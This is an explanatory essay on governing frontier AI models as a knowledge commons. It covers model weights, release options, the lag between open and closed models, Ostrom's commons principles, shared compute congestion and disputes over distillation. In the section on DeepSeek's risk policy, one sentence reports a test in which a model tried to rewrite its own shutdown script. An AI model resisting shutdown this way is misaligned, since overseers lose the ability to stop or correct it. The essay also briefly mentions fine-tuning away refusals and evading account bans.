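# Could frontier AI models be governed as a knowledge commons?

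## Frontier models, their weights and who can use them

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached at a given date. A handful of companies build these models, and each decides who may use its own, for what purposes and at what price. An alternative would be to treat them as a knowledge commons, in which a defined community makes and enforces the rules for sharing and maintaining a knowledge resource. Whether that could work depends a good deal on what a model consists of and how much control its maker keeps after letting others use it.

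### Weights, training and inference

A large language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next, using a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and they account for nearly all the difference between a capable model and a useless one. The program that does the arithmetic is short by comparison, and many engineers could write it.

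In the first seven months of 2026, the largest open-weight model that Chinese laboratories released each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of a report by Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. At one byte per weight, 2.78 trillion weights take up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary hard disk, so anyone with access to the file can easily copy a frontier model.

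Training sets the weights, which start as random numbers. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the software compares the prediction with the token that follows and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, then train further on examples of good answers and on tasks with checkable results. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to existing weights, with a much smaller body of chosen material. People use it to specialise a model or change its manner, and can also use it to remove the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the computer goes through the calculation once for each token of output.

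These activities need very different amounts of computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token and inference takes two. Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, and the rule counts only those active weights. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, estimates that training Alibaba's Qwen3-235B took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The model has 235 billion weights, of which 22 billion are active at a time, which implies roughly 36 trillion tokens of training text. A 1,000-token answer from the model takes about 4.4 × 10¹³ operations, so training used as much computing as 110 billion such answers. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens would take about 1/36,000 of the computing used to train it.

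Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, was never among the most expensive models to train. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, used about twice as much training compute. Its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which it labels speculative, are about 14 and 100 times the Qwen3-235B figure. Few organisations can pay to train models on that scale, but far more could afford to alter or run one if someone gave them the weights.

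Running a large model still takes powerful hardware, because all the weights have to sit in fast memory even when few are active. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the best models that fit on different machines, using an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best model that ran on one server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. 腾讯科技 reports that, among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads and those with over 100 billion for 1%. Users of the largest open-weight models mostly rent them from hosting companies, which can set up a service without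 the developer's permission.

### Six ways to make a model available

Developers have more options for releasing a model than the two categories, open and closed, that public debate tends to use. The important difference for governance is how much power each option leaves with whoever holds the weights.

| Form of release | What outsiders get | What the keeper can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, or whatever results the keeper publishes | Everything; outsiders may not know that the model exists |
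| Hosted access for all | Answers, through a website or a programming interface (API) | Log and filter requests, set prices and limits, change or withdraw the model, close accounts |
| Hosted access for approved users | Answers, sometimes with fewer filters | All of that, and also vet applicants and revoke approval |
| Weights for approved parties | A copy to run and alter on their own machines | Sue for breach of contract, inspect if the contract allows it, refuse the next version |
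| Published weights | A copy for anyone | Enforce the licence against users it can identify, withhold later versions |
| Published weights, data and code | A copy, and the means to study and repeat the training | The same as with published weights, though others can now build a successor without the keeper |

The main divide in this table is between hosting a model and handing over its weights. A company can cut off a user of a hosted model immediately, but once it hands over the weights, it cannot see what the recipient does with them, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Users can still partly copy a hosted model by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation.

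DeepSeek, one of the main Chinese developers, made the same distinction in a risk policy published on 3 December 2026. The company offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloads, mostly under the permissive MIT licence, and the policy requires separate approval for each channel, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The Chinese news site 观察者网 explains in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the approvals are separate because users can modify a downloaded model and run it without the safeguards built into DeepSeek's service. In a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's filters on and in 40% without them, ChinaTechNews reports.

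Licences give publishers some control over model weights after release. Epoch AI's database distinguishes unrestricted licences from those that limit certain uses and those that forbid commercial use. Such terms bind a large firm with a legal department but do little to stop someone who downloads a model anonymously and runs it at home.

Very few AI models are fully open. The Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) page describes open-source AI as AI that people are free to use, study, modify and share, and the Initiative's definition also requires developers to describe their training data. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that met the training-data requirement, although journalists and companies routinely call such models "open source". A Swiss public consortium went further by releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model it trained on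 public supercomputers. Outsiders who have only the weights can use and adapt a model, but they cannot find out what went into it or build its successor.

### Who controls the frontier in December 2026

The highest-scoring models are closed and come from American companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the highest scores in Epoch AI's figures from the spring of 2026. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that by 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models with 368 points on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale built to compare models from different years. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337 points. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was the best American open-weight model with 323. These rankings omit unreleased models, and Epoch AI notes that leading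 closed laboratories do not always release their most capable ones.

Chinese companies dominate the open-weight group. Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and DeepSeek's models account for most of the most popular open models on Hugging Face, and developers have built more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. 腾讯科技 reports that most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Several Western developers, including Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and Thinking Machines, released their own open models in the autumn.

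Open models lead on some measures of adoption and closed models on others. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter passes users' requests to many different models, but its figures exclude customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so they probably overstate the open models' share of use. Closed companies still earn far more money. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $65 billion in August, while granting that the newest open models could do many of the same coding tasks. Developers also need more than a model's weights to build a working product. In a developer survey for Mozilla, 79% of respondents used open models but only 51% had put them into production,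 against 63% for closed models. Respondents most often named the cost of infrastructure as an obstacle.

The supply of open-weight models depends on company policy. DeepSeek's December document bars the company from releasing the weights of a model that matches the frontier in a dangerous field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, unless an internal analysis shows an adequate margin of safety. The people who depend on DeepSeek's releases had no say in that rule. They may not be able to look it up either, since 观察者网 noticed on 4 December that the document had disappeared from the company's website.

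### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed models. Epoch AI calculated this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available, as ranked by its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. It then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores carry error, Epoch AI refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the refits. The lag averaged four months.

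That test is lenient toward open models. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. An earlier calculation for January 2023 to October 2025 had put the lag at three months, so it had grown slightly by the spring.

Mozilla used different data and found a similar lag, with open models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It fitted trends to time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In Mozilla's fit, the horizon of closed models doubled every 5.5 months, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). The horizon of open models doubled every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up within a year.

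Other evidence only weakly supports that expectation. Raschka counts the days between a public closed model first reaching a score and the release of the weights of a model that matches it. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The last is the shortest, but the four figures don't show a clear trend. The lag also grows while users wait for the next release. By 3 December, 29 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it had reached 93 days. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

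Hugging Face's autumn report puts open models two to five months behind the leading models on a composite ranking, but details relayed by 凤凰网科技 show that the gap varies widely between tests. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, two open models solved 69% of the tasks and the leading model solved 74%. On a benchmark of scientific work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%, and most of the open models scored under 10%. Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months in cyber capability.

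The headline figures may be too low. Developers can tune a model to benchmarks whose questions are public, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models do so more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Four months is therefore better read as a lower estimate of the lag in general ability, with a longer lag on unfamiliar work.

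### Five candidate institutions

Anyone with enough computing power can already run models roughly as capable as the frontier models of some months ago. Developers still control the newest models, and they decide what to build next and whether to keep publishing weights. Could the weights of frontier models, or access to their capabilities, be held and governed in common instead?

Frontier models could be governed as a commons under five institutional forms. Open release makes the weights available to everyone under a licence, much as open-source projects do with their code. With controlled sharing, a steward admits applicants who pass a review and accept conditions, as geneticists have long done with human genomic data. A research consortium modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, would have its member states jointly pay for frontier models and decide how to use them.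 Member ownership would give countries, users or citizens shares and votes in the organisation that holds the weights. A public option would add a publicly provided service, open to all, alongside those of private companies, as public broadcasters work alongside commercial ones.

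## What makes something a knowledge commons

Many people use "commons" for anything that everyone may use freely, such as a book whose copyright has expired. Researchers who study shared resources use it more narrowly, for a resource that a community governs. This meaning grew out of a long argument about grazing land. Open release would let everyone use frontier models freely, but it might leave nobody governing them.

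### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's village

The ecologist Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it but bears only part of the damage from the extra grazing, which all the herdsmen share. Suppose one more cow earns its owner 1 and does damage worth 2, split equally among 20 herdsmen. The owner gains 0.9, while the group as a whole loses 1. Every herdsman has the same incentive, so they all keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin wrote. His main subject was population growth, but readers remembered the pasture and his two remedies for overuse, private property and coercion by law or taxes.

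The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) collected cases of real shared pastures, forests and canals in *Governing the Commons*. One was Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people whose residents signed articles in 1483 to regulate their alpine meadows, forests and waste land. A rule of 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed over the winter. A local official fined people who broke it and kept half of each fine. The rule prevents herders from adding the extra cow in Hardin's example. It was still in force when the anthropologist Robert Netting studied the village in the 1970s, and the land had stayed productive for centuries.

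In Hardin's story, nobody has the right to turn a herdsman away or limit his herd. Hardin called this a commons, but Ostrom pointed out that it was open access, in which anyone may use a resource and nobody governs its use.

In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom wrote that some groups of users, but not all, govern themselves. They make workable rules, follow them if most others do, watch each other and punish cheats at their own expense. Hardin's prediction of overuse also held up in laboratory games where anonymous players could not communicate, but it failed when players could talk face to face.

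### Four kinds of goods

Some of the confusion came from mixing up a kind of resource with a way of running it. The political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom sorted resources by two properties. A resource is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if people can, at reasonable cost, keep others from using it.

| | Hard to exclude people | Easy to exclude people |
|---|---|---|
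| Rival | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Private good: a loaf of bread |
| Non-rival | Public good: national defence | Club or toll good: a theatre performance |

Rivalry and excludability both come in degrees. Until it is full, a theatre can admit another spectator without taking anything away from the rest of the audience. A file of model weights is non-rival, but it stays excludable only while its holder keeps it secure.

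The table doesn't show who runs each resource. A state, a company or a village can own a fishery, or it can have no owner. "Common-pool resource" therefore describes the problem that outsiders are hard to exclude and each user leaves less for the others. A commons is one possible solution to that problem. A public good is not a commons either, because "public good" also describes how a resource behaves, regardless of who runs it.

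### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom compared failed institutions with others that had lasted, in her main cases, for over a century. The successful groups' rules differed greatly from one another, so she looked for more general features and found eight that the successes shared and the failures mostly lacked.

1. The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries. A stranger who bought land in Törbel did not get grazing rights with it, because the villagers reserved the power to admit new members.
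2. Rules suit local conditions, and people who take more contribute more. Törbel's cattle owners usually owe labour or fees for the upkeep of the meadows in proportion to the number of cows they send there.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. All citizens of Törbel vote on the village statutes.
4. The users, or people who answer to them, do the monitoring. On the irrigated land around Valencia in Spain, farmers waiting for their turn at the canal can watch both the farmers ahead of them and the patrolmen they pay.
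5. Penalties start low and rise for repeated or serious offences. In three Japanese villages, patrols might ask an occasional offender for cash and sake, while the worst offenders risked ostracism or banishment.
6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Valencia's water court meets on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral and decides cases on the spot, without lawyers.
7. Governments respect the group's right to make its own rules. The Swiss cantons and federation accept the alpine villages' grazing organisations as legitimate.
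8. In large systems, small units govern themselves within bigger ones. The farmers on each of seven Valencian canals elect their own head, and the seven heads decide together when to bring in the procedures for low water.

Fifteenth-century account books from Castellón, a similar Spanish irrigation district, give an idea of how well people obeyed such rules. About 1,000 households each had roughly 25 chances a year to take water out of turn, and the books record about 200 illegal takings a year, or 0.8% of those chances. Guards must have missed some, but Ostrom points out that even four times that rate would be remarkably low. The fines were small, and farmers themselves reported about a third of the offences. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her 2009 economics award draws the general lesson that insiders monitor and enforce rules better than outsiders do, although policymakers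 had usually considered both to be jobs for the state.

The principles describe a pattern and don't guarantee success. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed over 100 studies that had tested the principles and found that about two-thirds supported them. Some of the researchers who disagreed had interpreted the principles very rigidly.

### From pastures to knowledge

Copying a dataset takes nothing away from the people who already have it, so Hardin's argument about overuse does not apply to knowledge. Charlotte Hess and Ostrom argued in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (2007) that people still have to govern knowledge, because storing it takes up limited facilities and keeping it reliable takes labour. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, gives two examples from AI. A benchmark becomes useless once developers have trained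 models on its questions, and a software library stops working as the programs around it change, so somebody has to keep replacing the questions and repairing the code. Researchers use the term "provision" for the work and money needed to create a shared resource and keep it useful. Neglect is a greater danger to shared knowledge than overuse, which is the main danger to a pasture.

In *Knowledge Commons Past, Present, and Future* (2024), the legal scholar Michael Madison thinks that Hess and Ostrom were too quick to extend their analysis of natural resources such as forests to ideas. Their 2003 article classed ideas, the objects that record them and the facilities that store them all as common-pool resources. Ideas aren't used up when people use them, although the archives and servers that store them can be destroyed or overloaded. A shared AI model would likewise combine a file that anyone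 can copy with computers that only a limited number of people can use at once.

In 2009, Madison, Brett Frischmann and Katherine Strandburg began building a separate approach, now known as the Governing Knowledge Commons framework. It is a set of questions that researchers ask about each case so that they can compare the answers. What knowledge do people share, and what problems does sharing it cause? Who belongs to the community? Which formal rules and informal habits govern how members produce and use the resource? What good and bad results follow for members and outsiders?

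The questions draw heavily on Ostrom's work, but the framework drops several of her assumptions. Unlike fish in a fishery, knowledge has to be produced by people, often through the very arrangement under study, and using it does not deplete it. A community's history and values may also explain its members' behavior better than rational self-interest does.

One of Madison's cases is Galaxy Zoo, in which thousands of volunteers classified galaxies from a large survey of the sky. A doctoral student at Oxford started the project because he had more data than he could handle, and team leaders specified the tasks, though it looked like a spontaneous collaboration of amateurs. The project had hardly any penalties for bad behaviour. Madison says the volunteers worked hard anyway because they came to see themselves as scientists. They also took some part in governing the project. A knowledge commons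 can apparently have a hierarchy, and it may not need all eight of Ostrom's features.

A commons can also be harmful. Madison's example is a cartel, whose members share knowledge under their own rules at everyone else's expense. If the leading AI companies pooled their weights and jointly decided who else could have them, they would also form a commons, and outsiders might be worse off than if the companies competed.

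### Who may change the rules

Anyone comparing plans for frontier models needs a firm test of what counts as a commons, because almost any scheme that shares something can be called one. In a commons the community makes its own rules, so the test is who may change them. Field research can be less strict. Madison sensibly advises scholars not to begin by asking whether something is a commons, since a strict definition may exclude cases they could learn from.

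Ostrom separates three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily use, like the limit on cows in Törbel. Collective-choice rules determine how people make and change the operational rules, which Törbel's citizens do by voting. Constitutional rules determine who takes part in those decisions and how the group sets its procedures. Ostrom describes people with no authority above the operational level as "stuck in a single-tier world", where they can only do their best within rules that others have made. Customers of an AI company are in this position when they accept its terms of use.

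Some evidence suggests that people behave differently under rules they had no part in making. Juan-Camilo Cárdenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) had villagers in Colombia play a game about harvesting a forest. In five villages, the players could talk to each other after the opening rounds. In five others, the experimenters imposed the harvest limit that was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. Villagers under the imposed limit harvested more than those who had only talked. Stricter inspection might have changed the result, though the researchers chose odds that were realistic for rural areas.

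The same question separates a commons from the arrangements that people most often confuse with it.

| Arrangement | Who may use the resource | Who may change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Open access, such as an unregulated fishery | Anyone | Nobody, as there are no rules |
| State ownership, such as a national forest | Whomever the state admits | The government and its officials |
| Commercial club, such as a private gym | Paying members | The owner |
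| Regulated utility, such as a private water company | Customers in its area | The company, within limits set by a regulator |
| Commons, such as Törbel's meadows | Members of the community | Members of the community |

Some institutions don't fit neatly into one row. A club is a knowledge commons if its members own it and vote on its rules, and the resource they share is knowledge. State ownership is harder to place, since voters in a democracy can replace the government that runs the national forest. But voters choose a government for many reasons, and forest users are a small part of the electorate, so these users have much less control than Törbel's herders. The historical commons were not always democratic either. Almost every household had political rights in some Japanese villages, but far fewer did in others. So whether users have enough say to make something a commons is partly a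 matter of degree.

### Three hard cases

Ostrom and Edella Schlager drew up a list of property rights that helps with borderline cases. As Ostrom explains in Ingram and Hong, the rights are access (entering), withdrawal (taking something out), management (regulating use and making improvements), exclusion (deciding who else may enter) and alienation (selling or leasing the other rights). An authorised user has access and withdrawal, a claimant also has management, a proprietor has those three plus exclusion, and an owner has all five. Members of many long-lived commons never had the right to sell. Schlager found that inshore fishers could organise themselves once they had management rights, and could do more if they could also keep others out.

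A company might publish a model's weights under a permissive licence but alone decide what the next version will be. Anyone can download the weights and alter their own copy, which is more freedom than any herder in Törbel had. But users do not decide what data goes into the next model, which safeguards it has or whether the company publishes it at all. Weights published this way are therefore close to open access, subject to the licence. Some users may well form a commons around a copy, for instance by maintaining an adapted version under joint rules. They would govern that version but still depend on the company for a successor, unless they could afford to train one.

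When a company opens its model only to approved applicants, they become authorised users and the company keeps the other three rights. Garrido-Merchán classes such a release as a club good. The company can nonetheless look more like one of Ostrom's institutions, because it knows who its users are, monitors what they do and may warn them before it suspends them. Counting how many of the eight principles a scheme satisfies would therefore be a poor way to identify a commons, since a well-run business can also have clear boundaries, good monitoring and graduated penalties. The model would be much closer to a commons if the approved users elected the body that sets the conditions of access and the company had to follow that body's decisions.

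Wikipedia was one of the examples that first led Madison and his colleagues to study knowledge commons, along with the open-source programs Linux and Apache. Anyone may read it, so to readers it resembles open access. However, its volunteer editors write most of its policies as well as its articles, and they choose the administrators who can block people for breaking the rules. Readers who want a say can start editing. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation limits the editors' authority, since it runs the servers and sets the site's terms of use. In Ostrom's terms, the editors control most operational and collective-choice rules and share the constitutional level with the foundation. That is enough control to make Wikipedia a commons, and it is a free one because its community chose to let everybody in.

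### A taxonomy of commons-governed AI

Garrido-Merchán has made the broadest attempt to apply these ideas to AI. His taxonomy divides what goes into AI into five layers: data, computing, models, energy, and shared benchmarks, documentation and software tools. Combining these layers with Ostrom's eight principles gives a grid of 40 cells, and an institution can occupy several of them. Garrido-Merchán also describes ten recurring types of institution. They include cooperatives whose members pool their data, groups of hospitals that train a model together without exchanging patient records, and research collaborations like the one that built BLOOM, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters that scientists trained on a public supercomputer.

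Garrido-Merchán's grid rates communities' institutions as most developed for governing data and least developed for energy, with few penalties for free riders short of expulsion across all the layers. Garrido-Merchán also argues that a commons covering only one layer is fragile. A data cooperative without computers must rely on someone who has them, and a group that trains a model on shared machines gains little if one member then restricts access to the weights. This reasoning is plausible, but there is little evidence so far that commons spanning several layers last longer. The ratings are Garrido-Merchán's own judgements, and most of the AI projects are less than ten years old.

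A more basic objection is that Garrido-Merchán's examples of a "public compute commons" fall short of the article's own definition of commons governance. The examples are the National AI Research Resource in the United States and EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, which both offer researchers publicly funded computing. Garrido-Merchán defines a commons-governed institution as one in which a community acts under rules it has given itself, as opposed to command by statute. Yet the article acknowledges that administrators, not users, decide who is eligible for the American resource and how much computing they get, and that the European programme is similarly far from governing itself. It calls the American scheme a "quasi-commons" and treats the shortfall as useful information because the grid shows exactly which functions are missing.

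That defence justifies the grid but not the name. Garrido-Merchán applies a stricter standard to models, counting published weights without collective governance only as open access. By the same standard, a scientist with an allocation on a public supercomputer is an authorised user, like a visitor with a permit to gather wood in a national forest. Both programmes are state provision, and they would become commons if the researchers who use the machines could change the rules for allocating them.

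## What would be shared: weights, access or the means to build models

A proposal to share frontier AI could concern any of four resources: the weights, hosted access to what the model can do, the computing power that runs it, or the means of making the next one, such as data, methods, staff and chips. One of these is often of little use without the others. Researchers with an allocation on a public supercomputer may have no frontier model to run on it, while people who download a model's weights may lack the computing power to run it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls published weights "inert" until somebody supplies the computing, further training and tools that people need to use them.

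The four resources belong in different cells of the Ostroms' table of goods, and some of them change cells.

| Resource | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the holder keep people out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, unpublished | No | Yes, while the file stays secure | Club good |
| Weights, published | No | No | Public good |
| Hosted access | Only when the computers are busy | Mostly, though some capability leaks | Club good, or private good at full load |
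| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Data and methods for the next model | No | Yes, while they stay secret | Club good, or public good once published |
| Staff and chips for the next model | Yes | Yes | Private good |

Weights, access and the means to build models are not by default common-pool resources like a fishery, where one person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out. But computing power becomes a common-pool resource within a group when the group gives all its members the right to use a cluster and no member can exclude another.

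Tan and colleagues classify frontier models as club goods or "impure public goods". They compare such models to an enormous library where the books are free but readers cannot find anything without hiring a guide. The comparison suits a model in use, but the weights and the computing power needed to run them require different rules. Limiting how many tasks each person may run would save computing power, but limiting how many people may copy the weights would not.

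### Publication is irreversible

A developer can publish a model's secret weights at any time, but it cannot make them secret again. Nobody keeps a register of the copies, and a copy runs without contacting the developer. People also compress and fine-tune the weights, so many of the files in circulation no longer match the original. Tan and colleagues point out that Meta's licence for its Llama models is explicitly revocable. If Meta revoked it, law-abiding companies would have to stop using the models, but everyone who had downloaded the files would still have them.

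Models are also harder to correct once their weights are published. The operator of a hosted model can replace a faulty version for all users at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. Anyone who had adapted the old weights would have to repeat that work on the new ones.

Members of a commons can try out most rules and change them later. The villagers of Törbel, for example, could tighten their limit on cows one year and relax it the next. But a community that votes to publish a model's weights gives up its power to decide who uses the model and to punish misuse, and later members cannot regain that power. Waiting delays public use by some months but leaves the community free to publish later or not at all. It would therefore make sense to require more than a simple majority for publication, particularly for a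 model whose dangers nobody has had time to study.

Weights also become harder to keep secret as more organisations hold a copy. If, for illustration, each holder independently had a 1% chance of leaking them in any year, the yearly chance of at least one leak among 50 holders would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. A single copy leaked to a public website has the same effect as publishing the weights. A group can avoid most of this risk by keeping the weights in one place and giving its members hosted access, but it then has to divide the computing capacity among them.

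### A shared cluster can fill up

Every answer from a model uses chip time that could have gone to another answer. Suppose a cooperative of 1,000 members runs a model on a cluster that can complete 100,000 tasks a day, with no rule for sharing that capacity. Each member sends 80 tasks a day, which takes up 80% of the capacity, and everyone gets quick answers. Then the members start using automated agents, and each member's use doubles to 160 tasks a day. The cluster now receives 160,000 tasks a day, 60,000 more than it can complete. After five days, 300,000 tasks are waiting, which is three days' work.

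Suppose the cooperative gets rid of the queue by dropping any tasks the cluster cannot finish, so members get answers in proportion to the tasks they send. Each member sends 160 and gets 100 done. A considerate member who goes back to 80 gets about 50 done, while one who doubles again to 320 gets about 200. Everyone therefore has a reason to send more tasks, including duplicates. If all of them go up to 320, each still gets 100 answers, and the cluster drops more than two-thirds of the tasks it receives.

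A quota of 100 tasks per member would produce the same number of answers without the waste, and members could choose the 100 tasks that mattered most to them. An equal quota would be crude if one member were a hospital and another a hobbyist. Charging for tasks or giving priority to urgent work might suit them better, but the members would have to agree on whose work is urgent.

Congestion on a shared computing cluster ends as soon as demand falls, whereas an overgrazed pasture may take years to recover. Computing time that nobody uses is lost, like water that runs past the farmers who share an irrigation canal, so a good rule would let members exceed their quotas when demand is low.

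On 19 July 2026, days after launching its Kimi K3 model, the Chinese company Moonshot announced that demand was approaching the capacity of its cluster and stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions (林, 2026, *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*). Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, said the company had to choose between turning newcomers away and giving existing subscribers a worse service. Moonshot's users had no vote on that choice, whereas a cooperative might have preferred to ration everyone's use.

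Other companies probably could not take the overflow, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) gave 27 July as the expected publication date. Any company with suitable hardware can run a model once its weights are published. This helps when chips are idle elsewhere, but it does not add to the total supply of chips. Tan and colleagues note that research funders sometimes pay for training but seldom for inference. One of the few exceptions is the National Deep Inference Fabric, an American project that runs open-weight models for researchers.

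### Distillation makes exclusion partial

Even if a company keeps its model's weights secret, others can copy some of the model's abilities by using its outputs to train a different model, a process called distillation. In the original form, a smaller "student" model learned to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to every possible output, which are more informative than the correct answer alone. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that the term now also covers looser methods. A developer can send a model thousands of questions and train its own model on the answers, or on the reasoning that led to them. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work.

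AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and they distil each other's too. Elon Musk testified in court that his company, xAI, had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. The dispute is about the scale of distillation and the use of deception. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

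Whether a good is excludable depends on how hard it is to keep people from using it, and for a popular hosted model this takes considerable effort. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but resellers get around the restriction with false identities and stolen payment cards, and they open new accounts when Anthropic bans the old ones. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The company now shows users only summaries of Claude's reasoning and can require suspicious accounts to prove their identity. Both measures also burden some honest customers.

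Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. It could have missed some, but the contrast with its public models suggests that a developer that vets its users can keep distillers out much more effectively. If a commons gave everyone hosted access, competitors could distil its model much as they distil Claude. Limiting access to a smaller group of members whom it knew better would give the model more protection.

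The law does little to prevent distillation, at least in the United States. Sokhansanj argues that copyright does not cover it, because an AI system cannot be an author and distillers do not copy the developer's code. A trade-secret claim is also weak when anyone with an account can obtain the model's answers. Sokhansanj wrote in July that that argument would change if distillers were obtaining full chains of hidden reasoning, but that there was no evidence of this. In September Anthropic alleged that several Chinese developers had done so. Sokhansanj sees more promise in legal action against people who use fake accounts to evade a ban. The keeper of a shared model would also have to rely mainly on controlling its accounts, because it would have no general property right in the model's answers.

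### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, about a week after Moonshot launched K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful publicly available model. Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. Earlier in the year Kratsios had called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of making open models, so he was objecting to the alleged secrecy and scale of Moonshot's distillation.

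Moonshot had already denied the rumour. On 21 July Huang attributed K3's performance to the company's own changes to the model's architecture and training. After Kratsios's post, Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Even Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who strongly criticised K3's release, said distillation could not account for the model's performance.

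China's foreign ministry also objected that the United States was politicising technology and trade, according to 北京青年报's *白宫官员指责月之暗面复制Anthropic模型 外交部回应* (2026). The commerce ministry said that American charges of industrial-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, as reported in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于"蒸馏"训练* (2026).

In its September report, Anthropic gave some of the details that Kratsios had left out. It attributed to Moonshot over 23 million exchanges between May and July. It also alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the answers for training. The great majority of those requests went to Claude Opus. The only attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu, another Chinese developer. Its account of Moonshot does not mention K3.

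Xian's joke is a fair but incomplete answer to the claim about Fable. Fine-tuning needs far less computing than the main training run, so Moonshot could have added some of Fable's answers at a late stage, but nobody has shown that it did. The joke also doesn't address distillation from older Claude models, which Anthropic says Moonshot had been using since before February.

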